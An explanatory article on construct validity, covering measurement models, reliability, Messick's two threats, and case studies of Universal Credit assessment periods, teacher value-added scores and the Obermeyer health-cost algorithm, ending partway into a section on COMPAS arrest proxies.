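# Construct Validity of Metrics: Does a Measured Quantity Capture the Concept It Claims to Measure?

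## What does a metric stand for, and what makes it valid?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support interpreting a measurement as a measure of a particular concept. The term comes from psychological testing, but the problem arises wherever people use a number to stand for something they cannot observe. They can record the number exactly and still be wrong about what it means. For example, a video platform counts clicks as a sign of interest, a health system uses patients' past spending to estimate how much care they need, and an AI developer reports a test score as evidence of reasoning ability.

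A construct is the abstract concept that a metric is meant to measure. Nobody can directly observe constructs such as interest, medical need or teacher effectiveness, so people infer them from things they can observe. An operationalization is the procedure that turns a construct into numbers. A proxy is an observable quantity used in place of the construct, such as clicks for interest.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers had often judged a test by how well it predicted some outcome. An employer who gives applicants a block-handling test can ignore what it measures as long as the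 scores predict good work. But no such outcome can settle whether a test measures a trait such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. You don't have to interpret the result if you only want to predict sweating. But a tester who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence to choose between that and other explanations, for instance that it measures academic ambition.

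Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought this tradition into computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. They observed that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and to judge a system mainly by how well it predicts unseen data. They argued that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization.

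### From an idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels of measurement: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. They adapted these levels from a 2001 scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. *Position* uses the running example of a metric for how much the text an AI system writes demeans social groups.

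The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. Here it includes every social group and every idea of what makes text demeaning. Nobody can count demeaning sentences yet, because two people who agree that a system should not demean anyone may disagree about which sentences do.

The systematized concept is an explicit definition chosen from that spread. The evaluators might decide to consider women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then turn to social psychology and linguistics for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They define one count for each pattern and specify that the counts add up to the total for a piece of output. The definition specifies what to count but not how to count it.

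The instruments are the practical means of counting. Evaluators who use human annotators have to decide whom to choose. Sociolinguists know how to spot the patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the evaluators need a procedure for adding up the results. Evaluators often go back and revise the definition because of the cost and feasibility of these instruments.

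The measurements are the numbers the evaluators get when they apply the instruments to actual outputs. These numbers also depend on which outputs the evaluators collect. Replies to ordinary customers would yield a different total from replies to people trying to provoke the system, so a total from one group would not describe the other.

Keeping the levels apart matters because a bad number can have different causes. If a colleague points out that the list of patterns omits common slurs, or people with disabilities object that it omits calling them "inspirational", the fault is in the definition, and better annotators will not fix it. If a bug leaves one of the counts out of the total, the instrument is faulty, but the definition may be good. Wallach and colleagues also argue that an explicit definition lets more people take part. A member of an affected group can dispute a list of patterns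 much more easily than scoring code.

They find that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, without first defining a systematized concept. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, use "mathematical ability" to illustrate what that step would settle. A software engineer may want to know how accurately a model calculates in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. These are two systematized concepts with the same name, so a test that is useful to the engineer may be of little use to the scientist.

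### Height, income and two paydays

Linking a construct to data always requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to write those assumptions down as a measurement model, a statement (often a formula) of how the construct relates to observable data. In the model, a latent variable represents the construct. This variable is not observed, so researchers use the data to estimate it.

They begin with a person's height, which most people would think of as directly measurable:

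measured height = true height + error

If the errors are independent and average out to zero, repeated measurement brings the average closer to the true height. With a typical error of 1 centimetre on a single reading, the average of 25 readings has a typical error of 0.2 centimetres. But somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. The errors may also be systematic. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. Averaging these reports would not remove the exaggeration, and a comparison of men with women would be wrong.

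Socioeconomic status is harder, since no ruler for it exists. It refers to a person's social and economic position relative to others, and the simplest operationalization reads it off income. Jacobs and Wallach split this into two assumptions:

status = income

income = recorded income

The first is the measurement model and the second is a model of the error in the record. Either can be wrong even if the other is right. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income suggests, even if the record of that income is accurate. A formula linking status to income could also include a curve or a random element, and setting the two equal is just as much an assumption as choosing one of those formulas.

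Jacobs and Wallach use Universal Credit, a monthly social security benefit in the United Kingdom, as an example of the second assumption failing. The government reduces the benefit as a claimant's earnings rise. Software calculates those earnings from payroll data by adding up the wages the claimant receives during a one-month assessment period, whose start depends on the date of the original claim. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined what happened when a payday moved.

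One of the claimants, Danielle Johnson, worked as a school dinner lady for £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. If 30 November falls on a Saturday, her October wage arrives on 31 October, the first day of a period, and her November wage arrives on Friday the 29th, the last day of the same period. The software records £944 for that period and nothing for the next, although her job and salary have not changed.

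The error did not cancel out over the two months. A working parent in Johnson's position could earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, before the benefit fell by 63 pence for each additional pound. In a period with no recorded wage, the allowance was wasted. With the April 2020 allowance of £292, the calculation for a £472 wage is as follows.

| How the two wages fall | Deduction, first period | Deduction, second period | Total |
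|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £113.40 | £113.40 | £226.80 |
| Both in the first period | £410.76 | £0 | £410.76 |

The one-day shift costs the claimant £183.96, which is 63% of the unused allowance. Claimants also faced overdraft fees and unpaid bills in the months when the benefit dropped. Human Rights Watch interviewed a single mother in London who was skipping meals so her children could eat (*Court Corrects Flaw in UK's Automated Benefits System*, 2020).

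The Court of Appeal agreed with a lower court that the outcome was "odd in the extreme". It accepted the government's reading that the regulation required the software to count both wages in the period in which they arrived. But according to a summary by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the judges held that the rule was so irrational as to be unlawful. New rules in November 2020 allowed officials to move one of two monthly wages into another period, and in August 2021 the government added automatic detection. Hall reported in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* in October 2022 that the software still missed some double payments. The change did not help people paid every four weeks, who still received two wages in some periods.

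### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat the Universal Credit error as a failure of reliability, the degree to which a measurement repeats when the thing measured has not changed. If the developers had checked whether a claimant's measured income depended on the start date of the assessment period, they might have found the problem before any claimant did. Jacobs and Wallach also cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher. A statistical model that inferred teaching quality from pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the swing casts doubt on the model. However, a measurement may also change because the construct itself has changed, just as most adults' measured height falls a little as they age.

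Validity asks for more than repetition. A number can repeat very well because it faithfully tracks the wrong thing, and a made-up case shows how far apart the two can be. A school gives a science test in which every question comes wrapped in a long paragraph. The score depends on knowledge of science, which is the construct, and on reading fluency, which is a stable influence that nobody wanted:

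score = 0.6 × science knowledge + 0.7 × reading fluency + noise

We measure knowledge and fluency on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and assume the two are unrelated. The noise, which covers luck and mood on the day, has a variance of 0.15 and is unrelated to both. Because the parts are unrelated, we can multiply each part's variance by the square of its multiplier and add the results, which gives a total variance of 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.15 = 1.

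Science knowledge accounts for 36% of the variance in the students' scores, and reading fluency accounts for 49%. If the students sit an equivalent test next week, their knowledge and fluency stay the same and only the noise changes, so the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. That correlation is the test's reliability, and more of it comes from reading fluency than from science knowledge.

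A student whose science knowledge is one unit above average and whose reading is one unit below has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. A student with the opposite profile has an expected score of +0.1, so on average the test ranks the student who knows less science higher, however many times they both take it. Averaging many sittings removes the noise and pushes reliability towards 1, but it raises the share of score variance that comes from science knowledge only to 0.36 ÷ 0.85, or about 42%.

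Reliability limits how valid a test can be. If the construct is stable, it can account for no more of the variance in scores than the share that repeats across measurements, so at a reliability of 0.40, at most 40% of the variance can come from the construct. Even a highly reliable test may not measure the construct at all, because all of the repeatable variance might come from something else.

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a numerical statement of construct validity would have to be this share, the proportion of the variance in scores that the construct accounts for. They added that testers can rarely calculate it. It can be calculated in the science example only because the example's inventor knows the formula. In practice, testers have to look for bounds. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the scores correlate 0.40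 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 36% (0.60 squared) is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity accounts for. The true share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

### Two ways for a metric to fail

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a metric leaves out part of the construct. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would have this fault. It could measure steering and parking very well, but it wouldn't measure how the driver copes with other traffic.

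Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in a metric caused by something other than the construct. The wordy science test, which is close to Messick's own example, is harder for poor readers, so their scores understate what they know. Scores can also be too high, as when a reading comprehension exam uses a passage that some pupils have already studied. Messick describes much of this variance as reliable, so a retest will not expose it.

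He considered both threats present in every assessment, and a single metric can easily have both. Judging socioeconomic status by the wages that reach a bank account in one month leaves out wealth, education and occupation. The figure also jumps when a payday falls on a weekend.

Deciding what counts as irrelevant takes some argument. Messick notes that skill at explaining mathematics might well contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes that skill. Whether the skill is a contaminant depends on which concept the test's users have chosen, which is another reason to write down the systematized concept first.

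### A matter of degree and of use

Jacobs and Wallach describe construct validity as always a matter of degree, which people have to support by critical reasoning, so nobody can establish once and for all that a metric is valid. This support can include agreement with other measures and success at prediction. Wallach and colleagues add that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, and that evaluators should reexamine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new setting.

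Messick treats validity as a property of the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on that meaning, not of the test itself, although some theorists reject this account. A teacher who uses the science test to decide which pupils need extra science lessons will send some who are good at science but read slowly, and will overlook some fluent readers who know little science. But a laboratory that hires technicians to work from long written manuals may need both science and reading, and could have good reason to use the same scores.

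## What evidence can show that a metric captures its concept?

No single result can show that a metric captures its concept, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach collected one test of reliability and seven of construct validity from political science, education and psychology.

| Test | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the number repeat when the construct has not changed? | Repeated measurements of the same people |
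| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | The judgement of people who know the subject |
| Content validity | Does the metric include everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? | A written definition to compare with the formula |
| Convergent validity | Do the numbers agree with other measures of the same construct? | An independent measure with good evidence behind it |
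| Discriminant validity | Do the numbers follow other constructs more closely than they should? | Measures of those other constructs |
| Predictive validity | Do the numbers predict relevant things that nobody used to build the metric? | Data from outside the metric |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the numbers support well-founded ideas about the construct? | A theory and the data to try it on |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the numbers? | Records of decisions and their effects |

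Teacher value-added models, which score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, can be checked against the whole list. Education Week (2017) reported that between 2010 and 2015 many American states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures, such as test scores. Districts used value-added scores to rate and sometimes dismiss teachers, and researchers and courts examined the scores closely.

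### How a value-added model scores a teacher

A value-added model predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores and background, and then credits the teacher with the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, give the basic form, which in words is:

score this year = a × score last year + background adjustments + teacher effect + error

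The teacher effect is the latent variable that represents the construct, teacher effectiveness. The multiplier a and the adjustments are estimated from the data on all pupils. Suppose the model predicts an average of 60 for a class and the class averages 63. If the pupils' individual errors cancel out, the teacher's effect is +3 points.

Many districts used a more elaborate model, the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. As Jacobs and Wallach describe it, a pupil's score equals the state or district average plus the effects of the pupil's current and previous teachers, weighted by how much of the teaching each did. EVAAS starts each teacher's estimate at the average and adjusts it up or down based on the data.

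### Does the score repeat?

Tim Clifford is the New York teacher whose score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in one year. In *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief*, Clifford (2012) wrote that he taught the same grade in the same school both years, with the same curriculum and many of the same lessons.

Clifford's case is extreme, but instability is common. In the studies that Bitler and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between a teacher's scores in different years ranged from 0.18 to 0.64. Scores can also disagree within a year. *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2* (Rubinstein, 2012) describes a New York teacher who scored 97 for sixth-grade mathematics and 6 for seventh-grade mathematics. Rubinstein, a critic of the scores, also looked at 5,675 elementary teachers who had taught mathematics and language arts to the same class. Their two scores differed by 22 points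 on average, and he saw almost no correlation between them. He probably understated the correlation. If the scores were unrelated percentile ranks, they would differ by about 33 points on average, so a gap of 22 suggests a moderate correlation.

Much of the instability comes from having so few pupils per teacher. Luck affects each pupil's result, and an event such as building work outside the window on test day affects the whole class. Bitler and colleagues give a formula for the share of the variance in teachers' estimates that reflects lasting differences between teachers:

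share = T ÷ (T + C + P/n)

T is the variance of the lasting teacher effects, C is the variance from events that affect a whole class in one year, P is the variance from luck among individual pupils, and n is the number of pupils. With made-up values of T = 4, C = 2 and P = 36, and one class of 24 pupils, lasting teacher effects account for 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 1.5), or 0.53, of the variance in scores. This share is also the expected correlation between scores from two such years. Doubling the class size raises it only to 0.59, because an event such as building work still affects the whole class. Using three years of data, with 24 new pupils each year, raises it to 0.77.

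Some of the instability may reflect real changes in teaching, since a teacher can have a bad year because of illness. But stable scores might only mean that the same teachers get the same kind of pupils every year.

### Are the scores plausible?

Jacobs and Wallach describe face validity as a "sniff test". It is subjective, but they consider it a prerequisite, because a metric that gives absurd results is unlikely to pass the other tests. In their view, value-added scores fail it because they swing dramatically.

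Bitler and colleagues looked for absurd results more systematically. Using data on more than 360,000 New York City pupils in grades 4 and 5, they ran value-added models on the pupils' height instead of their test scores. Teachers don't make children taller, so the effects should have been zero. But with models like those that districts use for annual ratings, a fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.65 inches to pupils' height. That effect was 0.22 standard deviations of pupils' height, compared with 0.29 standard deviations for mathematics scores and 0.26 for English scores.

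The false effects on height came mainly from chance differences between classes in a single year. If schools had regularly placed fast-growing children with certain teachers, those teachers' height effects would have recurred from year to year, but the correlation across years was close to zero. The effects also disappeared in models that used several years of data to isolate a lasting effect.

In *Can a teacher really impact student height?*, a Brookings article, the researchers objected to claims that they had shown all value-added models to be invalid. Their result is mostly evidence against the single-year scores common in school districts. It doesn't prove the multi-year models valid either, because a model that correctly finds no effect on height could still fail to separate good teaching from other influences on test scores.

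### Does the formula match the definition?

Content validity concerns what a metric includes and how its formula combines those parts. Jacobs and Wallach begin with contestedness, the extent to which people disagree about what the concept means, and ask researchers to state which meaning they have chosen. They treat teacher effectiveness as relatively uncontested, but a lawsuit in New York suggests otherwise.

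Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, sued after the state gave her 1 point out of 20 for pupil growth and rated her "ineffective". *Matter of Lederman v King* (McDonough, 2016) records her argument that 61% of her pupils met the state's standards in English and 72% in mathematics, compared with 31% across the state. A state official replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils scored well but had gained less than similar pupils elsewhere. Lederman and the state were defending different definitions of an effective teacher.

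Once the construct's meaning is settled, substantive validity requires the metric to include everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Test scores leave out whatever a teacher does for pupils that the test does not cover. Education Week (2012) described Abbott, a New York mathematics teacher who had a very low score although, by her account, her eighth-grade honours pupils had easily passed a more advanced algebra exam. The state test mattered little to those pupils because they already knew which high school they would attend. Their scores may have depended partly on how hard they tried, which would be construct-irrelevant variance.

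Structural validity concerns the form of the equation. EVAAS adds up the effects of a pupil's teachers, although the real relationship may be more complicated. Growth models also have trouble at the top of the scale, where pupils have almost no room to improve and can't show much growth, however good the teacher is. Lederman cited a pupil who had scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, in the 100th percentile, and whom New York's model predicted would score 399 the next year. The pupil answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, which gave a score of 377, and Lederman received 27 out of 100 for that pupil's growth.

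A metric with a good definition and a sensible formula can still produce wrong numbers. In Washington, D.C., calculation errors gave 44 of 440 teachers the wrong rating for 2012–13, and the district fired one teacher as a result (Ujifusa, 2014, *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*).

### Do independent measures agree?

Classroom observation is an obvious check on a value-added score because it also measures how well someone teaches. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, earned excellent observation ratings. Her school's assistant principal urged her to share her techniques with other teachers, according to the Education Writers Association's *One Teacher Feels Impact of 'Value-Added' Evaluations*. But her value-added score was low, and the district fired her.

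*When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) reported a possible explanation. More than half of Wysocki's pupils came from another school, which was under investigation for an unusually high number of erasures on its tests. Wysocki said that some pupils who had scored "advanced" the year before arrived with no reading skills. If someone had altered their answers, the model would have predicted far too high a score for them in her class.

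The designer of the district's evaluation system called such a gap between the two measures "quite rare" and said that it didn't necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. Wysocki lost her appeal. In *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, Resch (2016), who had built value-added models for the district, argued that the observations worked as a check because district leaders would notice if the two measures consistently disagreed. Only about 20% of the district's teachers received a value-added score, which initially made up 50% of their evaluation and later 35%.

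A single disagreement cannot show which measure is wrong, or how often they disagree. That takes a correlation across many teachers, which noise will weaken:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

This weakening, called attenuation, occurs because random errors add to the spread of each measure without making the two vary together any more. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.52, which is 0.8 times the square root of 0.7 × 0.6. Even if value-added scores and observation ratings measured exactly the same quality, with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, they would correlate at only 0.49. Researchers therefore need to check how noisy two measures are before concluding from a modest correlation that they capture different things.

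Agreement can also mislead. The formula assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but measures with the same flaw share errors, which raise the correlation. If another publisher wrote a science test as wordy as the one in the previous section, the two would correlate at 0.85, but that would not show that either test mainly measures science. Jacobs and Wallach warn of the same "false sense of security" when two crime-risk models both count arrests instead of crimes.

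Measures may also agree because people have made them agree. Teachers in Houston alleged that the school district required supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, but in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found enough evidence for a genuine dispute about whether it did. If the teachers were right, a match between ratings and scores in Houston is not evidence of convergent validity.

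### Do the scores follow something else?

A metric lacks discriminant validity if it correlates with some other construct more strongly than it should. The main worry about value-added models is that their scores reflect which pupils a teacher gets. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger, who found that one such model, EVAAS, gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. Jacobs and Wallach accept that more effective teachers might be avoiding those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequalities. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how strongly teachers' effectiveness is actually related to the pupils at their schools.

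Bitler and colleagues review several attempts to test models that estimate teachers' effects on pupils' progress. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein found that in several common models, pupils' future teachers appeared to affect their current progress. For example, fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect progress in fourth grade. Since teachers cannot affect the past, Rothstein concluded that these models did not properly account for how schools assign pupils to teachers.

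But when Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classes within Los Angeles schools, the existing value-added estimates predicted the results with little bias. A larger project replicated this finding. Another study followed teachers who moved between schools and also found little bias, although Rothstein and the study's researchers still disagree about how much bias remains. Random assignment is stronger evidence because it removes the influence of whoever normally matches pupils to teachers. It supports comparisons within a school more than comparisons between schools, because these experiments only reassigned classes among teachers at the same school.

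### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to examine convergent and discriminant validity together. They noted that a score depends partly on the concept and partly on the method used to measure it. For instance, people who like a teacher may rate that teacher highly on everything. To separate the two influences, researchers measure at least two concepts by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, pupils fill in questionnaires about their teachers' clarity and warmth, and trained observers rate the same two qualities. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

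| | Clarity, pupils | Warmth, pupils | Clarity, observers | Warmth, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, pupils | (0.85) | | | |
| Warmth, pupils | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Clarity, observers | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Warmth, observers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

Pupils' and observers' ratings of clarity correlate at 0.30, and so do their ratings of warmth. These correlations are some evidence of convergent validity, and they are higher than the 0.20 correlation between one group's ratings of clarity and the other's ratings of warmth. But clarity and warmth correlate at 0.65 when the same people rate both. Pupils' ratings of a teacher's warmth therefore predict their ratings of the teacher's clarity much better than observers' ratings of clarity do.

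The scores therefore depend more on who gives them than on which quality they are supposed to describe. Clarity and warmth correlate at 0.65 when the same raters score both, but at 0.20 when different raters score each. When different raters score the same quality, the correlation is only 0.30. Someone who saw only the 0.30 might find it encouraging, which is why Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to publish the whole table. They also looked for the same pattern of correlations among the concepts whichever method was used, which requires at least three concepts.

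Many of the real tables they collected looked similar. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. The correlations between the two measures of a trait were only 0.10 to 0.16, while different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 in the children's ratings. The word-association test was very noisy, with reliabilities from 0.28 to 0.42, but correcting for attenuation with the formula above raises the same-trait correlations only to between 0.18 and 0.28.

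The matrix works well only if the methods differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Both kinds may have been multiple-choice, so a general skill at taking such tests could have raised all the correlations. Researchers who apply the matrix to tests of AI models face the same problem.

### Can the scores predict something new?

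Out-of-sample prediction, the usual check in computer science, tests how well a model predicts the same quantity in data that its builders held back. Accurately predicting new pupils' test scores does not show whether those scores are a good measure of teaching. Similarly, a model may predict patients' health costs very well and still be a poor guide to their medical needs. Predictive validity instead requires a relevant outcome that the builders did not use.

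The best evidence for value-added models comes from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013). In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, they linked school records from a large urban district to tax records for about one million children. They compared pupils who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds but teachers with different value-added scores. A year with a teacher whose value-added score was one standard deviation higher raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, relative to an average of 37%, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3%. Girls who had such teachers were also less likely to have children as teenagers.

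Advantaged families might have obtained the better teachers, so Chetty and colleagues also studied what happened when teachers moved. If a high-scoring fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next fourth-graders will on average have weaker teaching than the previous group, although they come from much the same families. This comparison gave an effect on college attendance of 0.86 percentage points, almost the same as the earlier estimate. It was too imprecise to give a useful estimate for earnings.

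They also found that teachers' effects on test scores faded quickly in later grades, even though the effects on earnings appeared many years afterwards. Scores from the end of a teacher's year seem to contain some information about lasting benefits that later scores did not show.

These findings are good evidence that value-added scores carry some meaning, but they concern averages over many teachers, and a score that is useful on average can be badly wrong about one person. Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher in the true bottom 5% with an average one would raise a classroom's combined lifetime income by $250,000 in present value. If a district identified the bottom 5% from three years of test data, the average gain would fall to $185,000, because some of the teachers it picked would be better than their scores suggested. About 3% of the elementary mathematics teachers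 it picked would actually be above the median.

Chetty and colleagues measured only the part of teachers' long-term influence that correlates with higher test scores. A teacher who helps pupils a great deal in other ways could still get a low score. They also cautioned that teachers' scores might become less informative once districts used them for evaluation.

Hypothesis validity is close to predictive validity, and Jacobs and Wallach say the line between them is not always clear. Hypothesis validity requires the prediction to follow from a substantial idea about the construct. For example, many studies have shown that people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, so a measure of status should show the same pattern. Income mostly would, with exceptions such as wealthy students who have low incomes and good health care. Those exceptions can help researchers see what the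 measure lacks.

Jacobs and Wallach thought it extremely unlikely that such unstable value-added scores would support most hypotheses about effective teaching. The pupils' adult outcomes do support one important hypothesis, that good teaching has lasting benefits. If the pupils had shown no lasting benefits, researchers would have had to decide whether the scores or the hypothesis was wrong.

### What happens when people use the scores?

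Messick argued that the consequences of using a measurement are part of its validity. Jacobs and Wallach adopt this view and ask whether using a metric would compromise values that people want to uphold. A score can do damage even before anyone has decided whether it measures the right thing, as Houston's case shows. The school district defined teachers' effectiveness by their EVAAS scores and aimed to keep no more than 15% of those it rated ineffective. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

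SAS kept its software secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. An expert for the teachers failed to reproduce them despite having much more access than a teacher would. The district also refused to correct mistakes promptly, saying that a correction for one teacher would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and could change everyone else's score.

The Texas court ruled in May 2017 that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go forward, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were calculated correctly. It treated the validity of the scores as a separate matter, on which the teachers had to show that the scores had no rational connection with the goal of employing effective teachers. This is very difficult to show in American law. One of their own experts had agreed that EVAAS scores correlate with effectiveness if effectiveness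 means a teacher's impact on standardized test results. The judge rejected this second claim because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Courts in Florida and Tennessee cases had also upheld value-added evaluations under this lenient standard.

Lederman did better in New York, where McDonough set her score aside as arbitrary. He cited evidence that the scores were biased against teachers with very high- or low-scoring pupils, and the state's failure to explain why her score had dropped from 14 points to 1 in a year. The following year it was back near 14. He was most troubled by the rating system's fixed proportions, which labelled 7% of teachers ineffective even if every pupil in the state improved. But he did not rule on the system as a whole, because the state had already replaced the relevant rules.

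Value-added modelling can be done openly. Resch notes that the builders of Washington's model published technical reports on it and that similar program code was free to download. In Houston, the teachers and the district settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals over value-added scores there, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standards.

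## Why can an accurate prediction measure the wrong thing?

Machine-learning developers train a model on past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. Often the outcome they care about wasn't recorded, so they use one that was as a proxy label. For example, a hospital database records how much a patient's care cost but not how much care the patient needs. If developers use cost as the proxy label, the usual test on cases held back from training shows only how well the model predicts cost.

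*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what to predict, found that they usually start with a task that their existing data allow, rather than with the construct. They then revise the task, trading validity against other criteria as they make do with limited resources.

### A perfect prediction of cost

Suppose a health system wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most. What it spends on a patient depends on how much care the patient needs and how easily the patient can get it:

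cost = access × need

Access is 1.0 in group A and 0.75 in group B. Members of group B may live further from a clinic or find it harder to take time off work. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the system admits patients whose predicted cost is at least 6.

| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 6 (admitted) | 4.5 |
| 7 | 7 (admitted) | 5.25 |
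| 8 | 8 (admitted) | 6 (admitted) |

Patients in group A qualify at a need of 6, but patients in group B have to reach 8. More data would not help, because the model already predicts costs without error. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not reveal the problem either, even within each group. To find it, somebody has to measure need by something other than cost.

### The Obermeyer study

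In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex conditions extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

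Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

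To see how much this affected admission, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm looked fair when measured against its label, cost. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggested causes other than lack of coverage, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

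*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check of construct or predictive validity. This is plausible if the check covers only overall correlations, because sicker patients do cost more on average. But comparing patients' health at equal scores is also a test of predictive validity, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, and the algorithm fails it.

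Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. This table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
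|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from one label to another, although the models differed by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they captured. A developer who looked only at those measures might have considered the labels interchangeable.

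Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

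### Arrest as a proxy for crime

American judges often see a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS, one tool that produces these scores, rates the risk from 1 to 10. Jacobs and Wallach note that its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But arrest records miss crimes that the police never solve or hear about, and they include wrongful arrests.

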